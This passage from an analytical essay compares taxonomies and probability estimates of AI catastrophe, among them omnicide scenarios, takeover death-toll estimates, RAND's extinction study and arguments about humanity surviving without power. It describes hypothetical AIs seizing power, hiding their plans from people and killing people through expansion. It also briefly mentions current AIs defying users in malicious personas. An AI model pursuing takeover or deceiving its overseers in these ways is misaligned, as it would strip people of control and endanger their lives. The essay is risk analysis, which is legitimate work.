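That may help explain why "other" had the highest median. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up at the time. Apart from the superintelligence scenario, nearly all the scenarios under discussion in 2020 had become prominent only in the previous four years.

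Most respondents (69%) had lowered the probability they gave the classic superintelligence scenario since entering the field, though perhaps only because they now expected something else to go wrong first. Their work seems to have influenced their views a little. Astral Codex Ten notes that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and technical researchers somewhat more about AIs with the wrong goals.

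The survey predates ChatGPT, so it's a poor guide to how researchers would divide the risk now. In 2025, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment as a risk in its own right. *AI National Security Scenarios*, published in 2026 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has separate entries for rule by a single tyrant, loss of control to a rogue superintelligence, and people gradually losing their place in decision making because they adopt too much AI. Barnett's story would no longer have to go under "other" in that list.

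Not every recent list has such an entry. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) names three categories of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. The AIs in Barnett's scenario belong in the last category, but they go rogue only after people have given them nearly everything.

### Sorting by who kills whom

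*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, in response to people who ask how extinction would happen. Its decision tree first separates killing that no one intended from intentional killing, then divides the latter by who intended it: a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. An invented story illustrates each of the five resulting categories.

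In the story about states, countries program their drone fleets to strike back whenever someone crosses a set line, and one automatic response triggers the next. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and tries to bargain using a vaccine that only it has. In the story about individuals, people who want humanity gone rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works. In the last story, an AI that runs a social media service obtains a copy of an AGI, and the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots.

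In the story about unintended killing, robots become common, become good friends to people and win legal rights. They take over almost all the work and become the main producers and consumers, and people become a minority of voters. Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines then earns more than farming it, so food runs short. Some regions also have pollution that harms only living things. People protest, but they lack both the money and the votes to change anything, and most of them starve.

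Even this category has an unclear boundary. When some people try to take back power by force, the machines intentionally kill them "as pests". Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, an intent to kill only some people makes the whole disaster intentional if almost everyone dies as a result. The story still counts as unintended because the starvation has a different cause. If the machines had cleared the farmland to starve the rebels, the same number of deaths would count as intentional.

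Up to the famine, this story is nearly the same as Barnett's. Barnett's story belongs in the same category if its AIs also let people starve, and it counts as intentional killing by AI if they decide to get rid of people. If people live on without power, the story does not fit anywhere in the tree. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately left out ethical problems other than omnicide, except where they play a part in a story, and said this was not a judgement on how much those problems matter.

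They also left out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. Suppose Barnett's retired people live pleasantly but have fewer and fewer children, and the last of them dies of old age in 2300. Humanity would then be extinct without anyone having been killed, so the tree doesn't cover this ending either.

Comfortable survivors appear briefly in the paper. After the two AI systems in the story about AI intent win a world war, the remaining people lead pleasant and entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the ruling AIs build an economy that doesn't need people, and then turn the living world, including the people, into fuel and building material. The story illustrates how survival without power could be a stage on the way to extinction, but it doesn't argue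 that it must be. The paper's stories are all examples of omnicide, so each has to end with nearly everyone dead.

The tree works well for its own purpose because it separates cases that need different preventive measures, such as a terrorist attack and a famine that nobody planned. But it doesn't cover everything people call doom.

### Sorting by the world that results

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took the opposite approach in the 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark described twelve "aftermath" scenarios, and for most of them gave more detail about how people live than about how they got there. Conn (2017) summarised each in a line or two in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*.

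In three of the twelve scenarios, people live under an all-powerful AI. Under a "benevolent dictator", everyone knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. A "protector god" makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans, who feel like caged animals and lament their fate. Humanity lacks power in all three scenarios, which differ in how people feel and what they know. The protector god scenario is close to Greaves's case of a secret lock-in, except that the hidden ruler means well.

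Other scenarios leave people in charge, though not always happily. In one, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce enormous wealth, which they may use well or badly. In another, a surveillance state bans the relevant research. In two more, AIs replace humanity. "Conquerors" get rid of people as a threat or a nuisance, by a method people don't understand, while "descendants" give them a graceful exit and leave them feeling like proud parents. Both end in extinction, but many readers would find the second less terrible.

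SuperSummary's study guide sorts the twelve scenarios into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and futures where something prevents superintelligence. Innovation Vista, a consultancy that summarized the book, puts the zookeeper scenario under peaceful coexistence, along with the benevolent dictator and a libertarian utopia. People who consider disempowerment a form of doom would class the zookeeper scenario as doom instead.

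Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, presented the answers of the first 14,866 people to take a public survey that accompanied the book. Respondents said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrives, what a future civilisation should strive for, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. It was sensible to separate the question about control from the one about the ideal society, since someone may like living under a kind AI and still think that humans should be in charge. But the survey can't show what the wider public wants, because it was open to anyone who came across it, or which scenario is likely, because its questions were about wishes.

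Pressman (2025), in *Varieties of Doom*, described seven layers of doom. John David Pressman, who writes about AI on LessWrong, had sometimes given a P(doom) of 12% in private but found that the number lumped together outcomes less bad than death with others that were worse. The layers run roughly from the mildest to the most terrible:

1. Machines become better company than people, and people are left with a sense of their own inferiority.
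2. The hoped-for utopia never comes. People may live on a basic income at subsistence level, and they still grow old and die.
3. Wars with autonomous weapons and falling birth rates shrink humanity, while states invest in machines instead of people.
4. A successor species of AIs wipes humanity out.
5. An AI with a meaningless goal turns everything into something like paperclips.
6. Someone discovers a technology that can destroy civilisation, most plausibly in biology.
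7. AIs torture people.

The first two layers don't require that anyone lose power, so some of what Pressman calls doom is milder than disempowerment. The third, which Pressman considers closest to the most likely outcome, falls between survival and extinction. Pressman compares it to the history of horses in the United States. Their number fell from a peak of about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023. A proportional decline would return the country's human population to its 1906 size. If that happened through low birth rates, it wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

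Pressman also separates two futures in which every human is dead. If the successors are conscious, care about each other and enjoy themselves, Pressman values their future at 70% of what humanity could have made of the universe, compared with nothing for the paperclip future. To estimate how likely the good kind of successor is, Pressman gave each of six traits a probability between 80% and 99%. Multiplying these gave 46%, which Pressman lowered to about one in three because the list of traits was incomplete. Multiplying the chances that each trait is missing gave 0.00004% for successors with none of them.

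That last figure is stated with far too much confidence. Multiplying these numbers assumes that the traits are independent, but a single flaw in training could remove several at once, which could make the true figure thousands of times higher. Pressman did warn readers not to take the estimates literally. The distinction is still worth making, at least for those who share Greaves's view that a replacement for humanity could have value, because a list that sorts futures by whether people are killed puts both in the same category.

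The most explicit treatment of mild outcomes is a chart in Globaïa's *How It Could Go* (2026). It shows 26 futures as dots, and the reader can add eight routes to an AI takeover. A dot's horizontal position shows how much control humans keep, and its vertical position shows how well they live. Comfortable life under AI rule therefore falls in a separate region, where control is low and wellbeing is high. Readers can mark where doom begins with a horizontal line if they think only misery counts, or with a vertical line if they think loss of control does.

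Globaïa concludes from the clustering of the dots that most scenarios involve giving up control. This is true of the scenarios on the chart, but it isn't evidence that people will probably lose control, because the number of scenarios of each kind depends on how finely the person making the list divides them. Tegmark has three versions of life under an all-powerful AI, and a writer less interested in the subject might have had one. The dots' positions are also judgements, since wellbeing in an imaginary world can't be measured. In *Earth Is the Training Distribution*, Pharand-Deschênes describes Globaïa's AI pages as tools for discovery and education, which is a fair way to use the chart.

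The same web page has a second chart, which shows P(doom) estimates. The shape of each marker shows which question the person answered: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control, or whether things will go very badly. Globaïa also reports a newer AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, run in December 2024. Its median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. But the 2023 survey also had a median of 10% when its question mentioned loss of control, so the increase shows a change of opinion only if both figures come from the same wording.

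### A tree with blank probabilities

Participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to try research in the field, have built a tool that leaves the numbers to its users. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, introduced it in May 2026. The user names a danger, such as "everyone dies", and a period, such as 30 years. At each fork in the tree, the user then says how likely one kind of world is and how likely the danger would be in it. If E is the danger and A is the set of worlds in which AI makes it more likely, the top of the tree is

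$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that AI makes extinction more likely, and puts the chance of extinction at 20% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5%, or 17%.

The scenarios where AI adds to the danger differ first in whether the danger comes mostly from one AI or from several. If it comes from one, the next question is whether that AI has an internal model of the catastrophe and, if so, whether it expects its own actions to cause it. An automatic missile-warning system that starts a nuclear war, for example, has no model of the catastrophe. Working through these distinctions made the team take more seriously the possibility that a capable and otherwise aligned AI destroys humanity by mistake.

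The tool can also compare two people's answers and show which disagreements matter. In one of the team's examples, person A puts the danger from several AIs at 10% and person B puts it at 15%. If A accepted B's figure, A's total would rise by 2.2 points. That is 44% of the 5-point difference, so A gives a 44% chance to worlds where the danger comes from several AIs.

Readers on LessWrong objected to the choice of forks. Some thought it hardly mattered whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about the speed of AI progress, the success of alignment methods and the chance of an international ban. Herrington replied that in any shared structure, some parts will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. The team also had trouble agreeing. *Are we locked into p(doom)*, by one of the participants, reports that several members made their own trees. The first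 tree they worked on together started from "Dangerous AI occurs" and split into the AI's capacities and its environment.

The tree's forks all concern causes, and the outcome is just a label at the top, which the user can change from "everyone dies" to "humanity loses control". The second post in the *We made a map of the doom debate* series says that changing the outcome shouldn't change the scenarios much. That may be right for the ways AIs gain power, but whether people survive depends on what the AIs do with that power, and the tree has no fork for that. Barnett's scenario falls under danger from several AIs whether it ends in a comfortable retirement or in mass starvation, because the tree stops there. A user can still separate extinction from loss of control by filling in the tree once for each.

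### Overlaps and leftovers

Barnett's tale changes category when its ending changes in some of these schemes, but not in others.

| Scheme | Barnett's tale if people survive | Barnett's tale if people die out |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | "Other", or influence-seeking AIs | The same |
| Herrington | Danger from several AIs | The same |
| Critch and Tsimerman | No category | Unintended killing or killing by AI, but no category if births simply stop |
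| Tegmark, as summarised by Conn | Benevolent dictator, protector god or zookeeper | Conquerors or descendants |
| Pressman | First or second layer | Third or fourth layer |
| Globaïa | Little control, with wellbeing anywhere from high to low | Little control and the lowest wellbeing |

Only the schemes that describe the resulting world distinguish a good life without power from a bad one, but they are less useful for deciding what to do. Someone who wants to prevent the zookeeper scenario needs to know whether it would begin with a coup or with a long series of sensible-looking decisions to let AI handle things, and Conn's one-line summary doesn't include that.

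They also describe a single point in time, whereas in Barnett's tale things keep changing. Just after people retire, the AIs run everything but still do what people want. This stage would rank high for wellbeing on Globaïa's chart, but its position on the other axis depends on what "control" means. If it means that the AIs currently obey, people have plenty of it. If it means that people could enforce their wishes against the AIs' will, they have already lost it, and the later drift in values only reveals the loss. The headings in *60+ Possible Futures*, a brainstormed list open to readers' additions, have the same problem. They separate futures where people die from those where people survive and "things are somewhat normal", and a pleasant retirement could count as normal for years before it led to either outcome.

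Overlapping categories are a problem when people have to divide 100% among them. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to define their scenarios so that they wouldn't overlap, for instance by excluding wars from misuse, but acknowledged that the scenarios still weren't fully separate. A war between states might give influence-seeking AIs a chance to gain influence, so two respondents who expect the same events could choose different scenarios. Critch and Tsimerman solve the problem by assigning each outcome to the first category in their list that fits. If a state and its AI both intend to kill, the outcome is assigned to the state's category because it comes earlier. A different order would give different category totals for the same set of disasters.

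People's opinions are no easier to sort. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) found that the doctrines sometimes overlap and that many experts hedge between them. Pressman thinks arguments about AI risk rarely change minds partly because someone who stops believing in one layer of doom moves the anxiety to another.

Critch and Tsimerman's tree sorts omnicides by yes-or-no questions, such as whether anybody intended to kill, so every omnicide has a place and no "other" category is needed. However, "unintended" covers everything from a famine to a laboratory accident. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered more specific scenarios, which are easier to imagine but leave a large remainder. The mean share for "other" was 25%, even higher than the median.

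Nobody can tell from the published results how much of that remainder was about people who survive, and the three scenarios with misaligned AIs don't settle it. Respondents' median total for those scenarios was 50% (more than the sum of the three medians, since medians don't add). But a respondent who gave that total could have given the same answers with only futures where everyone dies in mind, or only futures where nobody does.

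## How do the numbers change when deaths and loss of control are counted separately?

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave three different estimates of the chance of a really bad outcome from AI. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

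*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down each number, with diagrams by two readers. The 22% for takeover consists of 15% for AI that people build and 7% for even smarter AI that those systems build later. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, those 9 points, and 15% for everything else that could go permanently wrong while technology changes very fast. People might drive themselves crazy or create a permanent dystopia.

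Subtracting the deaths from each total gives a table that Christiano did not draw:

| Cause | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Anything else | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Most people are still alive in 26 of the 46 points. AIs are in charge in only 11 of those 26, and the other 15 could include a human dictatorship.

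The subtraction is less exact than it looks because the three figures don't have the same time limit. Deaths count only if they happen within ten years of powerful AI, but the 7% covers a takeover "some day further down the line". Christiano told a reader that almost all of the takeover risk falls within the ten years. The limit on deaths is a bigger problem, because if AIs take over in the second year and most people die in the fifteenth, that future is counted under "most people survive". One reader calculated that if such late deaths had a probability of 3%, most people would die in 64% of takeovers (14 of the 22 percentage points) instead of half. The 26% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

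The 20% is the chance that most people die, meaning more than half, so the chance of extinction should be lower. Christiano warned that his numbers have "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer the same question with 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% had much to do with his research, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The figures assume that people make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. If they made no effort, he would have raised the 15% to about 50%.

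Christiano could thus have given 20%, 22% or 46% as his P(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several people's estimates without saying which kind of doom each one covers. Elon Musk's is around 20%, which is close to Christiano's figures for deaths and takeover but less than half his figure for a spoiled future, so it isn't clear whether the two men disagree.

Extinction's share of doom varies a lot from person to person. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction by that date makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's total. For Christiano, the death of most people makes up 43% of the total, and extinction presumably less. Another forum user, replying to Christiano, put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20% rather than 30%, because in about half of the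 takeovers this user imagined, many people live reasonably well. The user's numbers were close to Christiano's, but the user took this mostly as a sign of how uninformative such numbers are, which seems fair.

In 2022, Nate Soares and a colleague, Rob Bensinger, sorted possible futures into seven grades by their value, from "Strong Utopia", where the future realises at least 95% of its potential value, down to "Strong Dystopia", which is about as bad as physics allows. Soares gave rough probabilities for each grade in four situations, including one where people build misaligned superintelligence. He expected that building AGI with current methods would, by default, lead to a universe with almost nothing of value in it.

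This scale doesn't count deaths. Its "Unconscious Meh" grade covers futures about as good as an empty universe, with little or no conscious experience. Human extinction caused by AIs without feelings belongs in that grade. The comfortable Earth under AI rule might belong there too, or one grade higher in "Conscious Meh", depending on whether its 10^16 happy lives count as "a lot" of experience. The scale is useful for judging how much of the cosmic endowment goes to waste, but not for estimating a person's chance of being killed.

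Soares also considered a humanity that never builds superintelligence, and gave it only a 20% chance of keeping its part of the universe. He put the chance that aliens would take it at 50%, and the chance that AI built by aliens would at 30%. If that's right, people might well lose control of their future in the very long run even if AI on Earth never threatened them. The estimates rest on a chain of arguments about how common intelligent life is, and Soares said they might change with a few more minutes' thought.

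### Deaths in a takeover

Christiano's figures imply that about half of takeovers kill most people, but don't show why. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt built an estimate from separate causes of death. Greenblatt thinks that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of extinction, and that about 50% of the people alive at the time would die, on average across the possible outcomes.

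The largest cause of death is industrial expansion. AIs indifferent to people might build so much industry that they boil the oceans or strip the living world for energy and materials, killing people as a by-product. The takeover itself could also kill people, since AIs might find it easier to win or keep power with fewer of them around. Failed takeover attempts could cause mass deaths too. AIs might also want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them.

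| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; 30% of people die in expectation |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A slight motive might be enough, because sparing people would take so few resources. But Greenblatt gives a 20% chance that it fails, since the AIs might be impatient, be racing each other to expand, or never get round to such a minor aim. This gives people a 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% chance of being spared. Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, and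 so lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the chance of being spared to about 72%.

That leaves 28% for mass death. Greenblatt lowers this to 25% because the AIs might not want to expand quickly. He then puts extinction from this cause at 15%, but gives no calculation for this step. The 30% expected deaths consist of these 15 points, about 7 from futures where a large share of people die but not everyone, and about 7 from futures with fewer deaths.

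Adding up the three chances of extinction gives 24%, or a little over 22% if they are independent and can overlap, and Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average. The total is then

$$0.25 \times 100\% + 0.75 \times 35\% \approx 51\%$$

The 35% roughly follows from the estimates for the individual causes. If we again assume that the causes are independent, the combined chance that they lead to deaths without extinction is between 35% and 40%.

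The arithmetic is therefore sound, but every input is a guess, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". The first guess, an 85% chance that AIs would care even a little, matters most. A reader who followed the same argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% gives people only about a 13% chance of being spared by industrial expansion, which raises the chance of mass death from this cause from 28% to 87%. In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another reader argued that a slight motive wouldn't be enough by default. Greenblatt disagreed, and neither side had an experiment or a historical case that could settle it.

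The 50% is an average across all takeovers. In Greenblatt's estimates, nobody survives a quarter of takeovers, and about 65% of people survive the rest on average, so the 50% doesn't mean that a takeover would probably kill about half of humanity. Someone who accepts these estimates and puts the chance of a takeover at 40% should therefore put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 10% and the chance of a takeover with survivors at 30%.

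Greenblatt's definitions also affect the result. "Death" includes scanning people's brains into a computer against their will, and rewiring people until they are effectively someone else. Extinction counts only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, and not if people make an informed decision to stop existing. A takeover requires AIs to seize power, so the estimate doesn't cover a future in which AIs acquire nearly everything through trade and mostly keep their side of the deals. People could lose their power that way without anyone dying, but that possibility doesn't lower Greenblatt's figures.

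Greenblatt thinks that whether 25% or 90% of people die in a takeover shouldn't change anyone's plans much, because humanity loses its power and probably most of the cosmic endowment in either case. That's reasonable for a totalist, but for someone who cares mainly about people alive now, the difference is about five billion lives.

### All or nothing?

An average death toll of 50% could come from takeovers that each kill about half of humanity, or from a mix of takeovers that kill no one and takeovers that kill everyone. In 2026, John Clark Levin argued for something much closer to the mix in a series of forum posts, *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions.

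One of Levin's arguments is that people would fight back. If they learned that AIs were about to boil the oceans, they would resist desperately, and would either win or give the AIs a reason to exterminate them. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AIs cared enough about people to take power without killing, which is probably the harder way to do it, but not enough to avoid causing those deaths afterwards.

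Levin also argues that defences hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low, but once they are full and medicine factories have shut, deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then there may be nothing left to stop a massacre.

Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that do kill someone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill a middling share such as 35% or 50%, because very few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. Levin thinks that, similarly, few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. Within a few decades of Hiroshima, people could have destroyed a city centre tens of thousands of times over, and a superintelligence might likewise have far more destructive power than it needed to kill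 everyone.

Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue superintelligence would calmly calculate what it would lose by sparing people. When today's AIs defy their users, Levin says, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona, and an AI in that state might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

The arguments about collapsing defences and air crashes are relevant only to partial killing. They assume that an AI is already attacking people, or that a plane is already crashing, and concern only how many people die. They give no reason to think that an AI would attack. People can also lose control without dying. Passengers on a hijacked plane may all land safely in a country they didn't choose, and a count of deaths would not distinguish that flight from an ordinary one.

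Levin's other two arguments do bear on disempowerment without killing. If people fight every attempt to take power, few takeovers will happen without deaths. But people fight when they notice a threat and think they can win. In Matthew Barnett's scenario, AIs take over the work and then the decisions, so people have no obvious moment to start fighting. The argument from irrationality weakens the hope that AIs would spare people because doing so takes few resources. It is less clear that this argument makes extinction likely, since an AI in a psychotic state may also be bad at the long, careful planning a takeover requires.

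One weakness of the air-crash comparison, even as an account of partial killing, is that a crash is over in seconds, while a struggle for power could last years and stop at any point. The Second World War killed nearly 4% of humanity, equivalent to about 300 million people today, which is in Levin's middle band. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant expected around a billion deaths from disasters such as huge wars and mass slaughter by AIs trying to secure control. Another found this a bit suspicious and asked for a scenario in which that many people die without extinction or something close to it.

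Levin adds that expected deaths are about 89% given a takeover, which is much higher than Greenblatt's 50%. The post doesn't show the calculation, but the number comes out almost exactly if one assumes that half of humanity dies on average in the middle band, and then leaves out the 63%:

$$\frac{0.29 \times 100\% + 0.08 \times 50\%}{0.29 + 0.08} \approx 89\%$$

Levin doesn't say so, but the arithmetic seems to imply that almost no takeover is bloodless, because the whole 63% has to consist of futures in which AIs don't take over. Levin describes the low-death futures as ones where the AI is well enough aligned or constrained, which fits this inference, but an AI could also take over and kill hardly anyone.

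If b is the probability of a bloodless takeover, expected deaths given a takeover are about 0.33/(0.37 + b). That is 70% if b is 10 of the 63 percentage points, and 50%, the same as Greenblatt's number, if b is 29. So Levin and Greenblatt could agree about every future in which people die and still give very different numbers because one of them leaves out bloodless takeovers. Levin, like Greenblatt, doesn't think the difference should affect what most people do.

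### How hard would extinction be?

Greenblatt and Levin mostly ask what AIs would do once they had the power to kill everyone. A team at RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked whether AIs could have that power. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

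Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, though civilisation might not. The warheads would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and they couldn't irradiate all the farmland.

Disease was more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

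Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's yearly plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The hypothesis didn't quite hold, and the team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but possible. They thought an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its plan, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. The Sociable (2025) reported the result as showing that AI is "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own, but the team had studied a hypothetical AI that might meet all four conditions.

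An AI that controls launch systems or chemical plants and no longer needs people is already well on its way to a takeover. RAND's analysis therefore suggests that AIs would probably gain a great deal of power before they could kill everyone, and there may be futures in which they gain that power but don't go on to kill everyone. RAND didn't estimate how likely these futures are, because it didn't ask whether an AI would want to kill people.

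In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such risks, replied that a conqueror rarely needs to kill many people. In 1940, the Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 people in the country. An AI with that kind of control could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else, by whatever method it chose. The group also objected that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three threats people already know about.

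Rotterdam is a hand-picked example, and the Dutch army had already been fighting for several days. But it shows that far more people can lose control of their country than die, and that deaths can come much later, and it counts against Levin's view that people would resist to the end. It also shows the danger of surrender, since the occupiers went on to murder most of the country's Jews.

RAND's study has a larger gap when compared with Greenblatt's, because it treats the aim of killing everyone as a requirement for extinction. The team says none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. In Greenblatt's estimate, most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, and the AIs don't aim to kill everyone. The RAND result is therefore good evidence that an AI that doesn't yet run the world would find it hard to deliberately kill everyone with familiar weapons, but it offers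 little evidence about what happens to people once AIs run the world.

### Base rates for death and control

There are no past AI takeovers to count, so Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI in some way. The rate at which those events led to disaster gives a prior, or starting estimate, which people can then adjust. The average prior for extinction by 2070 is between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on how the classes are averaged. The average prior for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI will control is 16–26%.

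These are Freitas-Groff's weighted averages for a fifty-year period:

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New species with superior abilities | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Governments and companies | none | 20% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | 0.005% | none |
| Faulty products | 2.3% | none |

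The entry for earlier inventions gives a probability of extinction even though none of them caused one. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that, after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at 0.5/(n + 1). With ten such inventions, the chance would be about 4.5%. The result depends heavily on how many inventions one considers threatening and on the choice of formula.

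The figures for new species are just as sensitive. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. But chimpanzees and gorillas are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they haven't wiped out any species. Dividing that half by the eight living species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. So the estimate is 450 times smaller if one thinks AGI would resemble a typical primate rather than humans.

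Freitas-Groff presents the much higher numbers for loss of control as the distinctive result of the exercise. But in the class of new species, to which Freitas-Groff gives most weight, the two averages are nearly equal, with extinction slightly higher. The gap comes from the other classes, which Freitas-Groff considers much less informative, except for known threats such as asteroids, which have only an extinction figure.

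Several of those classes also don't measure power over people. The figure for AI systems so far is based on how much work machines could do, but a machine can do someone's work without controlling them. A government that spends a large part of a country's income may still answer to its voters. A 20% share of resources is also different from a 20% chance of a takeover, because AIs could be certain to hold a fifth of the world's wealth and still leave people in charge of the rest.

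Freitas-Groff says that the chance of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should lie somewhere between the two ranges. The higher range is too broad a measure of disaster because AIs could control a lot of resources and use them to make humanity's future better, while extinction alone is too narrow. That leaves a wide interval, from a small fraction of 1% to about 26%, even using only the averages. The estimates give a reason to take both dangers seriously, but they can't show how much likelier one is than the other.

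### Survival without power as the likeliest outcome

Vladimir Nesov expects permanent disempowerment, the middle level on a scale of doom that runs from extinction at the bottom to eutopia at the top. Nesov puts extinction at 15–30% and assigns about 90% of the remainder to permanent disempowerment. That makes 63–77% for disempowerment and about 7–9% for anything better. Nesov's P(doom) could be as low as 15% or as high as 93%, depending on whether doom includes outcomes where people survive without power.

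These numbers are personal judgments, like Christiano's. Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that if AGI arrives soon and companies carry on as they are, AIs will probably care at least slightly about people's welfare. People might then have anything that relatively modest resources can buy, while AIs take nearly all the rest.

The estimates disagree most about what share of the bad futures has survivors in it:

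| Person | Bad futures included | Share with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeovers | Most people survive the first ten years in 50% |
| Greenblatt | AI takeovers | Someone survives in 75% |
| Levin | The 37% of cases with more than 1% of people killed | Between 1% and 99% of people survive in 22% |
| Nesov | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | People survive in 68–84% |

Levin's share is so low mainly because it leaves out cases with almost no deaths, and Nesov's is so high partly because it includes futures without a takeover. Nesov counts people as disempowered if they don't eventually own, as individuals, at least whole stars or an equivalent amount of computing power, even if nobody broke a law or took anything from them. Greenblatt would leave out a future where AIs honestly earn almost everything, but Nesov includes it, arguing that very capable AIs could easily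 make any way of gaining power look legitimate.

One forum user who discussed these numbers with Nesov thought the middle level was a "knife's edge", because AIs would have to care enough to avoid killing people, either as rivals or by accident, but not enough to respect people's wishes for very long lives or a share of the universe. This user expected either extinction or utopia. Like Levin's air crash argument, this is a reason to think outcomes cluster at two extremes, but it directly concerns people who survive without power.

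Nesov replied that AIs seem on course to be aligned with people roughly as people are aligned with each other. Most people wouldn't kill a stranger to get their house, but they wouldn't give the stranger a tenth of what they own either. If AIs are like that, the middle level covers a wide range of motives. The comparison is plausible for AIs trained on human writing, though people have also exterminated weaker groups to take their land.

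The two also define utopia differently. The same user wouldn't consider it tragic if 90% of the galaxy went to alien purposes and 10% to human flourishing. Nesov doesn't expect AIs to give people even 1%. But a tenth of the galaxy contains billions of stars, so that future could also meet Nesov's standard.

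## What is the mildest outcome people call doom, and why is it hard to define?

Many people would be content to live well without owning a star. On 30 December 2025 David Denkenberger, an engineering professor in New Zealand, tried to find out where people draw the line. In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members worry about AI, Denkenberger asked for the mildest scenario that readers would still consider doom. They marked their answers on a scale of eleven outcomes, running roughly from worst to best:

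1. There is suffering on a catastrophic scale.
2. Humanity goes extinct.
3. AGI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever.
4. AGI expands so fast that Earth overheats, but it shelters about a thousand people in a bunker, and humanity eventually repopulates the planet.
5. AGI freezes people before Earth overheats and revives them once the planet has recovered.
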